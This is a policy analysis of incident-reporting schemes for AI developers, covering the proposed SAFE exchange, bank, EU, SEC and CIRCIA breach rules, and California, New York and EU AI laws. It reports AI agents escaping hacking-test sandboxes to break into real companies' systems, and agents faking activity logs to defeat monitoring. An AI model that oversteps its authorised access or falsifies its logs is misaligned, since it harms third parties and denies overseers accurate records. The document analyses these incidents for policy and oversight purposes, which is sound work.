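Birch has to wait longer because the agent has not entered its systems. Birch is at risk but not obviously "affected", and none of the five steps requires Alder to call Birch or the testing firm. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance would analyse the reports it receives and notify the parties concerned. But if Alder takes the full four business days to report, Birch could run tests on the same open connection all week. If Alder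 made the discovery on a Thursday, the report would not be due until the following Wednesday, whereas a bank in FS-ISAC can warn other members the same night.

Four business days is long enough for the confidential first report that SAFE would expect. Anthropic had found three incidents by Friday 24 July and disclosed them publicly on Thursday 30 July, four business days later. OpenAI also publicly disclosed its incident involving Irregular four business days after hearing from the firm.

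Google took about seven weeks to publish, well past 30 days. The draft might still not have forced it to publish sooner, because the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and Alder could probably cite a legal constraint in most incidents.

OpenAI was slow to notify the victim in another case. In June one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company should have been much faster. He also said that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know at once. SAFE's timetable would accommodate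 both, with a quick notice first and the analysis later.

### The evidence and the review

Alder would also have to preserve its records of the weekend. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) gives a long list of what this could include:

- the prompts, the agent's recorded steps and its use of tools
- logs, settings, and the versions of the model and its safeguards
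- the identities and credentials the agent used, and any human approvals
- the outside services involved and a complete timeline.

Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record everything it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison merges two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA works mainly from written reports, while the NTSB's accident investigators use flight recorders. If SAFE's experts examined an agent's records, they would be doing some of the NTSB's job as well as NASA's. A company may also be more reluctant to hand over a recording than a written account.

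*What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), by the AI company TinyFish, objects that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can recognize, since an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may go unnoticed. This is a real risk with developers that keep poor logs. But Dogwood's records could still prove that somebody had entered its database, and a published list at least tells developers what to record before anything goes wrong.

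Reviewers would then examine the whole system: the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, the monitoring, the people operating it and the suppliers. In Alder's case, they might ask whether the agent noticed that Dogwood was a real company, why no safeguard stopped the agent, and who was watching the alerts on Saturday.

To help Birch, reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or software supplier had undermined a protection that the developer was relying on. Alder assumed that its test had no internet access, but the testing firm had left the connection open. Once reviewers established this, they would know that the firm's other customers might have the same problem. They would also have to examine the model's conduct, so neither Alder nor the testing firm could settle the matter by blaming the other.

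The draft suggests that developers prevent this kind of incident by blocking outgoing connections by default, allowing the agent to attack only listed targets, and having someone independent check that the test is isolated. It also suggests monitoring the agent's actions in real time and stopping it automatically whenever its permission is in doubt. The isolation check looks particularly useful, because someone testing the connection at Irregular directly could have found the problem without waiting for a model to misbehave.

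### Who would control the findings

Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. None of the five had a model involved in the summer's known break-ins, and Hugging Face was a victim of one. But some sell products that SAFE might recommend. CrowdStrike, for instance, sells security monitoring, and Cisco sells equipment that can block network connections.

The Open Secure AI Alliance also takes a side in a dispute among AI developers by campaigning for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents them as a foundation of secure AI. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* connects the alliance's launch with the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Red Hat, one of the drafters, has contrasted the proprietary models behind a recent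 security failure with the open-weight models it credits with the defence. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so they would be reporting their failures to people who argue that closed models are the problem.

The reports would go to the alliance itself. Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which makes the arrangement more neutral because the foundation is a non-profit and does not compete with AI developers. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* presents the foundation as a neutral home where competitors can work together. As the title indicates, though, the foundation shares the alliance's view of open models, and it had joined as a partner at the launch. Much would depend on whether the foundation's own staff or members' employees read the reports, since Alder would be much more guarded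 if the analyst worked for a rival.

The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would treat open and closed systems equally and that no vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. That should prevent Alder from vetoing an unwelcome conclusion. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes letting the company involved correct errors and point out specific dangers in publishing, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. He would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, so that developers outside the scheme could also use them.

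Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, who once reported a mistake of his own to NASA, objects that SAFE has no public institution playing NASA's role. He compares it with the internet's naming system, which moved towards private management in 1998 and, in his view, took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident from the start, but without a veto or access to confidential reports.

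Banks have managed without a public body at the centre of FS-ISAC, but its members mostly report attacks by outsiders. SAFE's members would be judging harm their own products had done to others, so the public has more reason to want someone independent involved. Observers could partly fill that role by checking how SAFE classifies incidents.

### Reporting without a safe harbour

SAFE has no formal safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If Dogwood sued, its lawyers could ask for the evidence Alder had preserved for SAFE. Alder would probably have to keep much of that evidence anyway once it expected a lawsuit. The added risk is greater with near misses, because a company might otherwise have deleted the records before anyone thought of suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing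 Act would probably not protect a record of who had approved the test.

The public report creates another problem. In the earlier example with a $30 million penalty for concealment, silence cost Alder an average of $15 million, a confidential report $7.4 million and publication $20 million. A report to SAFE may lead to publication a month later. If r is the chance that it does, and the other figures stay the same, the average cost in millions is:

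20r + 7.4(1 − r)

This exceeds 15 once r is above about 60 percent. Alder would then do better to say nothing, unless breaking its promise to SAFE increased the penalty for concealment. The vague exceptions to the 30-day deadline would let companies avoid publishing, but without them some companies might not report at all.

The alliance is relying on the habits of security companies, which already share a great deal of information about threats. Google did so in the Drift case, but it was describing an attack on other companies. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He was speaking within days of the draft's release, before anyone had needed to send SAFE an embarrassing report.

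Lawmakers or regulators would have to grant a safe harbour, and the summer's incidents may have made one harder to obtain. Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots receive. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot, whereas the public learned of the AI break-ins only when companies chose to disclose them. He asked what SAFE could offer in place of the pressure to report that comes from being observed. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That record would be valuable to researchers, but it gives Alder little reason to contribute first.

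### The developers that have not joined

OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. They were still not members by early October, and neither were Google or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). These are the four developers whose models entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum.

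Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out of the alliance over concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reported. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all models. Since his objection is to the alliance's position on open models, Anthropic might find it easier to join SAFE if the exchange were separate from the alliance's campaign.

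OpenAI's absence is harder to explain. Like Google, it had signed the open letter that led to the alliance. When someone asked about OpenAI at a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, but did not say that OpenAI was one of them. Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to "get in front of" the debate in Washington about new AI laws. A developer that prefers legislation, or a different voluntary scheme, may not want to help Nvidia do that. OpenAI said in October that it supported reporting rules set by law or regulation, though it did not commit to a deadline of its own.

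The alliance has continued to grow. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the software company had joined on 19 October. SAFE was still a request for comments in September, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

Even without the largest developers as members, SAFE could learn about some of their incidents from the other organisations involved. Hugging Face, which is a member, could have given SAFE the server name it found in July, but SAFE would still have needed a contact at OpenAI who recognised it.

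## Breach-reporting laws for banks, infrastructure and listed companies

Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but many companies already have a legal duty to report breaches. Depending on the law, a firm must tell its customers, a public authority or its investors. None of these general laws requires a breached firm to warn its competitors, so Birch would hear of Alder's breach only if the supplier or an authority passed the news on.

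### Suppliers that must warn their customers

American suppliers to banks have had to warn their customers of serious disruptions since 2022 under *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a joint rule of the three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC). A supplier must contact each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its service for four hours or more, or probably will. If the bank then judges that the effect on its own operations is serious enough, it has 36 hours from that judgement to tell its regulator, which it can do by phone or email.

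The rule also specifies whom to call, which Alder's engineer would have struggled to find out. The supplier must notify a contact the bank has given it in advance or, if there is none, the bank's chief executive and chief information officer. This duty applies regardless of the terms of their contract.

The regulators had first proposed a stricter rule that would have required a supplier to give notice immediately if it believed in good faith that an incident could disrupt its service. Some commenters objected that this would produce many needless or inaccurate warnings. The final rule requires notice only after the supplier makes its own determination, and it excludes near misses.

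The four-hour test suits an outage better than a theft. Okta's support system kept working while the intruder copied customers' files, so the rule probably would not have entitled a bank among those customers to a notice. In the Drift case, service stopped only on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens to shut the intruder out. If a bank's Drift connection fell under the rule, that cancellation would have triggered the notice, two days after the last known theft from Salesforce records.

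The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, does cover thefts of personal data that don't disrupt a service. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor must notify the controller "without undue delay after becoming aware of a personal data breach". The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the data-protection authority. If someone stole Alder, Birch and Cedar's records about European customers from their supplier, the supplier would have to notify all three, even if its service kept running.

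But the GDPR protects only personal data, so an intruder who copied model weights or source code from a supplier would not normally trigger it. It also sets no deadline in hours for the processor, and it does not help while the supplier still doubts its customers' warnings, as Okta did.

### Reports to European authorities

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states apply through their own laws, covers 18 sectors and includes cloud providers and data centres. A company must send its national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In the warning, the company says whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notice.

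Under NIS2, the authorities have duties too. The response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the company wants it. If the incident concerns several member states, the authorities inform the other countries affected. The company must tell customers who may be exposed to a significant threat what they can do about it. That could help Birch, whose key the intruder has copied but not yet used. The directive also provides a narrow safe harbour, under which the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability.

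A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to financial firms since January 2025. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the update.

DORA also lets financial firms share threat information in trusted groups, provided they protect confidential data and follow competition law. Joining a group is voluntary, but a firm that joins must tell its supervisor.

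More unusually, DORA lets European supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical, inspect it, recommend changes, and fine it daily if it withholds information. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors also receive reports from banks across Europe, so they may be able to see that several banks have traced a problem to the same supplier.

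### CIRCIA

The United States has no general equivalent in force yet. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the duty to report begins only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues a final regulation. A company would then have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) says CISA estimates that its 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology.

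CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final CIRCIA rule, then missed two later targets. It sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final terms are not public. They are expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

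The Act itself already limits how officials and courts may use a report:

- Regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained solely from a report to CISA, unless they accept such reports in place of their own.
- Nobody can sue a company for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court.
- Journalists and competitors cannot obtain a report through a public-records request.
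- CISA must remove the victim's name before it shares the information with other companies or the public.

As under the 2015 information-sharing Act, Alder's customers could still sue over the breach itself, but Alder's lawyers would no longer have to worry about the report being used as evidence.

If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it learns through the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, so a company that stays silent risks losing much of CIRCIA's confidentiality protection.

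The same power makes CISA less neutral than NASA, which cannot force pilots to give it information. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that CIRCIA would turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority".

### Notices to investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States must also tell their investors about a material breach, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, gives them four business days to file a public report on the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. The four days start when the company decides that the breach is material, which can be weeks after discovering it. The company must decide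 "without unreasonable delay", according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a firm that sells data on SEC filings.

Navient, a student-loan company, learned on 8 June 2026 of a ransomware attack on an outside law firm that held its borrowers' data. It judged the attack material on 29 June and filed on 2 July, within the four-day deadline. But another client of the law firm that relied on public filings would have learned of the attack 24 days after Navient did. The SEC also lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, so a filing may contain no threat indicator for others to search for.

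The materiality test works badly for shared breaches because it measures harm to the reporting company's investors. A stolen key that could ruin a small customer may be trivial to a trillion-dollar supplier. Google's incidents in the Irregular tests were probably immaterial to its shareholders, even if they mattered to the three companies that Gemini entered.

The SEC can also punish companies for misleading statements about a breach. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management program, Orion, and used it to get into customers' systems. Four technology companies among the victims later agreed to pay penalties for playing down the breaches: $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast (Paganini, 2024, *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures*).

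In October 2024, the SEC announced penalties against Unisys, Check Point, Avaya and Mimecast. Mimecast had known of its breach since 2021 and the other three had known of theirs since 2020. The companies' statements predated the four-day reporting rule, so the SEC relied on the general ban on misleading investors. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* distinguishes two kinds of fault. Unisys and Check Point had described break-ins as a hypothetical risk when they knew of real ones. Avaya and Mimecast had admitted to a breach but left out details that the SEC considered important.

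Two SEC commissioners dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they accused the agency of making rules through enforcement and relying on immaterial details. The cases against Avaya and Mimecast partly support the objection, since a lawyer could conclude from them that a specific statement is riskier than a vague one. But the SEC penalized the companies for what they told investors, and a private call to another victim would not have exposed either company to the same charge.

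The penalties were also small. In Alder's example, a penalty of about $4.7 million made a confidential report cheaper than silence, and even Unisys paid less than that. Shareholder lawsuits can add much more. The SEC dropped its separate case against SolarWinds in November 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported two months later that lawyers still expected the agency to scrutinise disclosures about breaches.

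### Evidence from the older notification laws

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules makes firms warn each other sooner. The best evidence concerns older laws that require firms to tell people when someone steals their personal data. These laws took effect in every American state between 2003 and 2018, and researchers have looked for an effect on identity theft.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. They used the fact that states adopted the laws at different times. Their data covered reports of identity theft in 50 states over 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, and their model was roughly:

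log(reported thefts) = b × law + other factors + state effect + period effect + error

"Law" is 1 if the state has a notification law in that period and 0 otherwise. The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, such as California having more identity theft than North Dakota, and the period effect allows for changes that affected the whole country. The other factors include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The coefficient b is the change associated with the law after accounting for all of these.

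In a manuscript version, Romanosky and colleagues estimate the reduction in identity theft at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. Their model uses all reported identity theft, because victims often don't know how a thief got their details. They assume that the laws changed only the identity theft that came from breaches. They found no further reduction in states with stricter laws.

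The result depends on the years studied. Romanosky explained in a guest post, published by the blogger Dissent in *Recommended* (2010), that an earlier version of the study had found no effect.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared individual provisions by matching each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of states that had not, chosen to fit the state's earlier trend. Basic notification laws cut reports of identity theft by about 5.6 percent. A duty to notify a state regulator as well was associated with a fall of 9.6 percent. Kesari suggests this is because regulators have more skill and resources than the average consumer, but the method cannot show why the provision worked.

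Some states allow firms to skip notification when they judge the risk to consumers to be low. In states that did not allow this, reports of identity theft rose by 4.9 percent. Kesari found little evidence that the rise occurred simply because extra notices prompted more people to report thefts. The finding is consistent with the concern that people miss important notices when they receive too many. The estimate is based on victims' own reports over about twenty years, a short period for this method.

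However, Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, or in misuse of the data over the longer term. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because notification laws reveal ones that would otherwise stay hidden. Better reporting could therefore have masked a real fall in breaches, but it would not explain why the study found no fall in misuse.

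Notification laws are supposed to improve security partly because firms fear losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with the 2014 breach at the retailer Home Depot, in which intruders used a supplier's stolen login to take 56 million card numbers. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. The stores near a Lowe's should have lost more sales if customers were angry enough to leave, but they did not.

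The sales estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. A shop that sells timber also has less to lose than a company that sells login services. Still, if managers overestimate how many customers they will lose, they have less reason to hide a breach than they think.

### Duplicate, premature and unused reports

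A bank with shares listed in New York and a branch in Frankfurt might have to report one breach to the SEC, a European financial supervisor, a data-protection authority and its American banking regulator, each with its own deadline. CIRCIA could require it to report to CISA as well. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* cites a 2023 government review of 52 existing or proposed federal reporting requirements. Companies commenting on CISA's draft rule complained that it would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

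Officials accept that duplication is a problem. CIRCIA exempts a company that has already reported to another federal agency, if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The bank regulators' simpler remedy was to ask for a short call with no form, and a company can make several such calls in an hour.

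Premature disclosure is mainly a problem with public notices. In 2025 banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the four-day rule, arguing that it forces companies to publish while an attack may still be under way and helps extortionists put pressure on victims. The concern about extortion has some basis. In November 2023, when the rule was not yet in force, a ransomware group reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

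Companies were still filing under the SEC's rule in July 2026. The rule offers some protection against this by letting the US Attorney General ask for a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, but companies rarely obtain one. A confidential report to CISA or a notice to a customer avoids most of the problem, because the intruder doesn't see it.

Authorities may also collect reports without warning anyone. The American bank regulators want early notice so they can react before a threat spreads, but their rule does not require them to alert other banks. CIRCIA's text goes further, requiring CISA to promptly review reports of continuing threats for indicators it can share. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told MeriTalk that the agency already uses reports to "warn potential targets". On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form for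 recording attacks in standard terms, which should help analysts notice when the same intruder has attacked two victims.

CISA's shortage of staff and the decline of its automated sharing service are reasons to doubt that it could warn other victims quickly. A 72-hour deadline also leaves it little time. The intruder in the Drift case needed five days at Cloudflare. If another intruder took that long, a report filed at the deadline would give CISA about two days to find and warn other victims.

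### Which laws already bind AI developers

Most of these laws apply to a company because of the data it holds, the service it sells or its stock-market listing. Training AI models is not enough on its own to bring a company under any of the laws in force.

| Law | AI developer | Its cloud supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | Only if it performs a service for banks that the rule covers | On the same condition |
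| GDPR | Yes, for personal data within the law's reach | Yes, usually as a processor |
| NIS2 | Only if it also provides a listed service, such as cloud computing | Yes, unless it is small |
| DORA | Indirectly, through contracts with financial firms | Through contracts, and by direct supervision if designated as critical |
| CIRCIA | Not yet | Not yet |
| SEC rule | Only if it is a public company, as Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent are | On the same condition, which Oracle and CoreWeave meet |
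| US state notification laws | Yes, for residents' personal information | Usually must tell the customer that owns the data |

The GDPR is therefore the law most likely to help when an intruder steals user records from a supplier that several developers share. If the intruder takes model weights from a privately held developer, these laws may not require a report. CIRCIA could change that in the United States, because the 2024 draft covers larger companies in the information technology sector, whether or not a breach involves personal data.

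These laws fit the 2026 test breaches even less well. Dogwood, the invented payroll company, was neither a customer of Alder nor an investor in it when Alder's agent broke in. Dogwood might have to report the theft of its records once it learned of it, but none of the laws in the table appears to require Alder to tell Dogwood about the breach.

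## Incident-reporting laws for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. These laws apply to companies based on the models they train, so they can cover privately held developers that most of the general breach laws do not. The table compares their main terms, except the lists of reportable events, which need more explanation.

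| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, with the same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
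| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A special office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
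| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### California's injury condition

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

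- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

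A catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Copying a model's weights doesn't immediately injure anyone. Suppose a thief copies Alder's weights in March, and in November a criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable only in November, and Alder has 15 days to report it after discovering its connection to the death. Birch may have been vulnerable to the same thief since March and needed the warning then.

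SB 53's whistleblower protections define an incident more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. But this definition only helps decide which employees the law protects. To be protected, an employee must still have reason to believe that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that the developer has broken the law's other rules.

A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

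### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amendments reduced these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

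The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four categories almost word for word, including the injury condition on weight theft. But it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, starting when they learn enough to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if they have not yet reached a conclusion. Under the American bank rule, by contrast, a supplier can wait until it has determined for itself that there is a problem.

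New York also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A developer in the position of Irregular's customers could blame the testing firm in court but would still have to report the incident.

### The European duty

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, one of four duties it places on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

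A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Under its ninth commitment, developers agree to track and document relevant information, report incidents without undue delay, and take corrective action throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines of two and five days. Developers that do not sign the Code must still report incidents under the Act. Signatories can expect less paperwork, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

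The European rules are vaguer than the American ones about what to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* criticizes the Code for leaving the criteria for serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some room to decide what counts as one.

### Three events under each law

In the original example, an intruder used a stolen access token to read Alder's customer records. Neither state law requires a report, however many customers are affected, because the intruder did not access any model weights and no model misbehaved. The European duty covers incidents involving a model, so it probably doesn't apply either. The GDPR would apply if the records included personal data within its scope.

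Now suppose the intruder copies Alder's model weights and nobody is hurt. California and New York still do not require a report. Weights can be worth billions of dollars, but the billion-dollar threshold applies only when a model has done one of the three things on the list. Here a human copied the weights, and the model did none of those things. In Europe, copying the weights of such a model would almost certainly count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer following the Code would have five days to report it.

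In the third event, Alder's agent leaves a test and copies payroll records from Dogwood. The two state laws apply only if the agent injures somebody, does more than $1 billion of damage, or deceives Alder in the way the fourth category describes. The European duty probably applies, but the unclear criteria matter most in this case because Alder could argue, as Google did about Gemini, that an intrusion without damage was not serious.

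| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access token exposes customer data | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Someone copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Almost certainly a report within 5 days |
| AI agent enters another company's systems | Report only after an injury, damage above $1 billion or qualifying deception | Same test as SB 53 | Probably a report within 5 days |

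The European duty was already in effect when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is unclear whether any of the developers reported the summer's incidents to the AI Office.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the summer hacks

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the law didn't cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. Nobody had been killed or injured, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

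The remaining category was deception, the fourth in the law. It is the only category with an exclusion for evaluations, and that exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion in July when it said that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

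In late August, after Snow had testified, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for defeating a developer's monitoring. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the incident after all, if the agents' behaviour also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. People can easily disagree about what counts as "materially increased", and the developer judges first because it decides whether to file.

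Lawmakers knew the law's thresholds were high when they passed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met them at the time. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed the bill's definitions, including one that merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

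Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check because the reports are confidential. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

### Who would receive a warning

None of the three laws requires a developer to warn a competitor, another customer of the same supplier, or the company its agent broke into. Birch would have to rely on the authority to pass the news on.

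California's office must review developers' reports and may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention sending them to other developers. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with names removed, so an incident reported in February might not appear until the following January. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include a threat indicator or the name of a supplier, the details Birch would most need.

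Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face or Irregular could have used it, but the office may ignore reports from outsiders. According to the same page, California's public bodies can join an ISAC for state and local governments for free. So the office that receives AI incident reports is already connected to a warning network, but the network is for government agencies.

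New York will have the kind of contact details that Alder's engineer lacked, because every large developer must give the state three contacts and keep them up to date. But the main contact's job is to answer questions from government, and the state will not publish the details. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office may send incident reports only to other government bodies. The office can also consider further requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase is vague, but it might allow New York to make developers explain how they would warn each other.

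AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes how incident reports in Europe go to the Commission and national authorities to give regulators a current view of the risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that collaboration between developers, researchers and regulators is important, but only as a general principle, which is much less specific than a requirement for one developer to warn another about a breach.

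Reporting deadlines would limit an authority's ability to warn others, even if it wanted to. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July 2026, and Irregular alerted OpenAI on 29 July. If each law had covered Anthropic's discovery and Anthropic had reported on the last permitted day, New York's authority would have received the report on 27 July, in time to alert OpenAI two days before Irregular did. The European deadline for a serious breach would have fallen on 29 July, too late for an earlier warning than Irregular's. California's would have fallen on 8 August, after OpenAI and Meta had both made their incidents public.

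### Proposals since August

On 22 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the statement, in which OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that try to get around a developer's own security.

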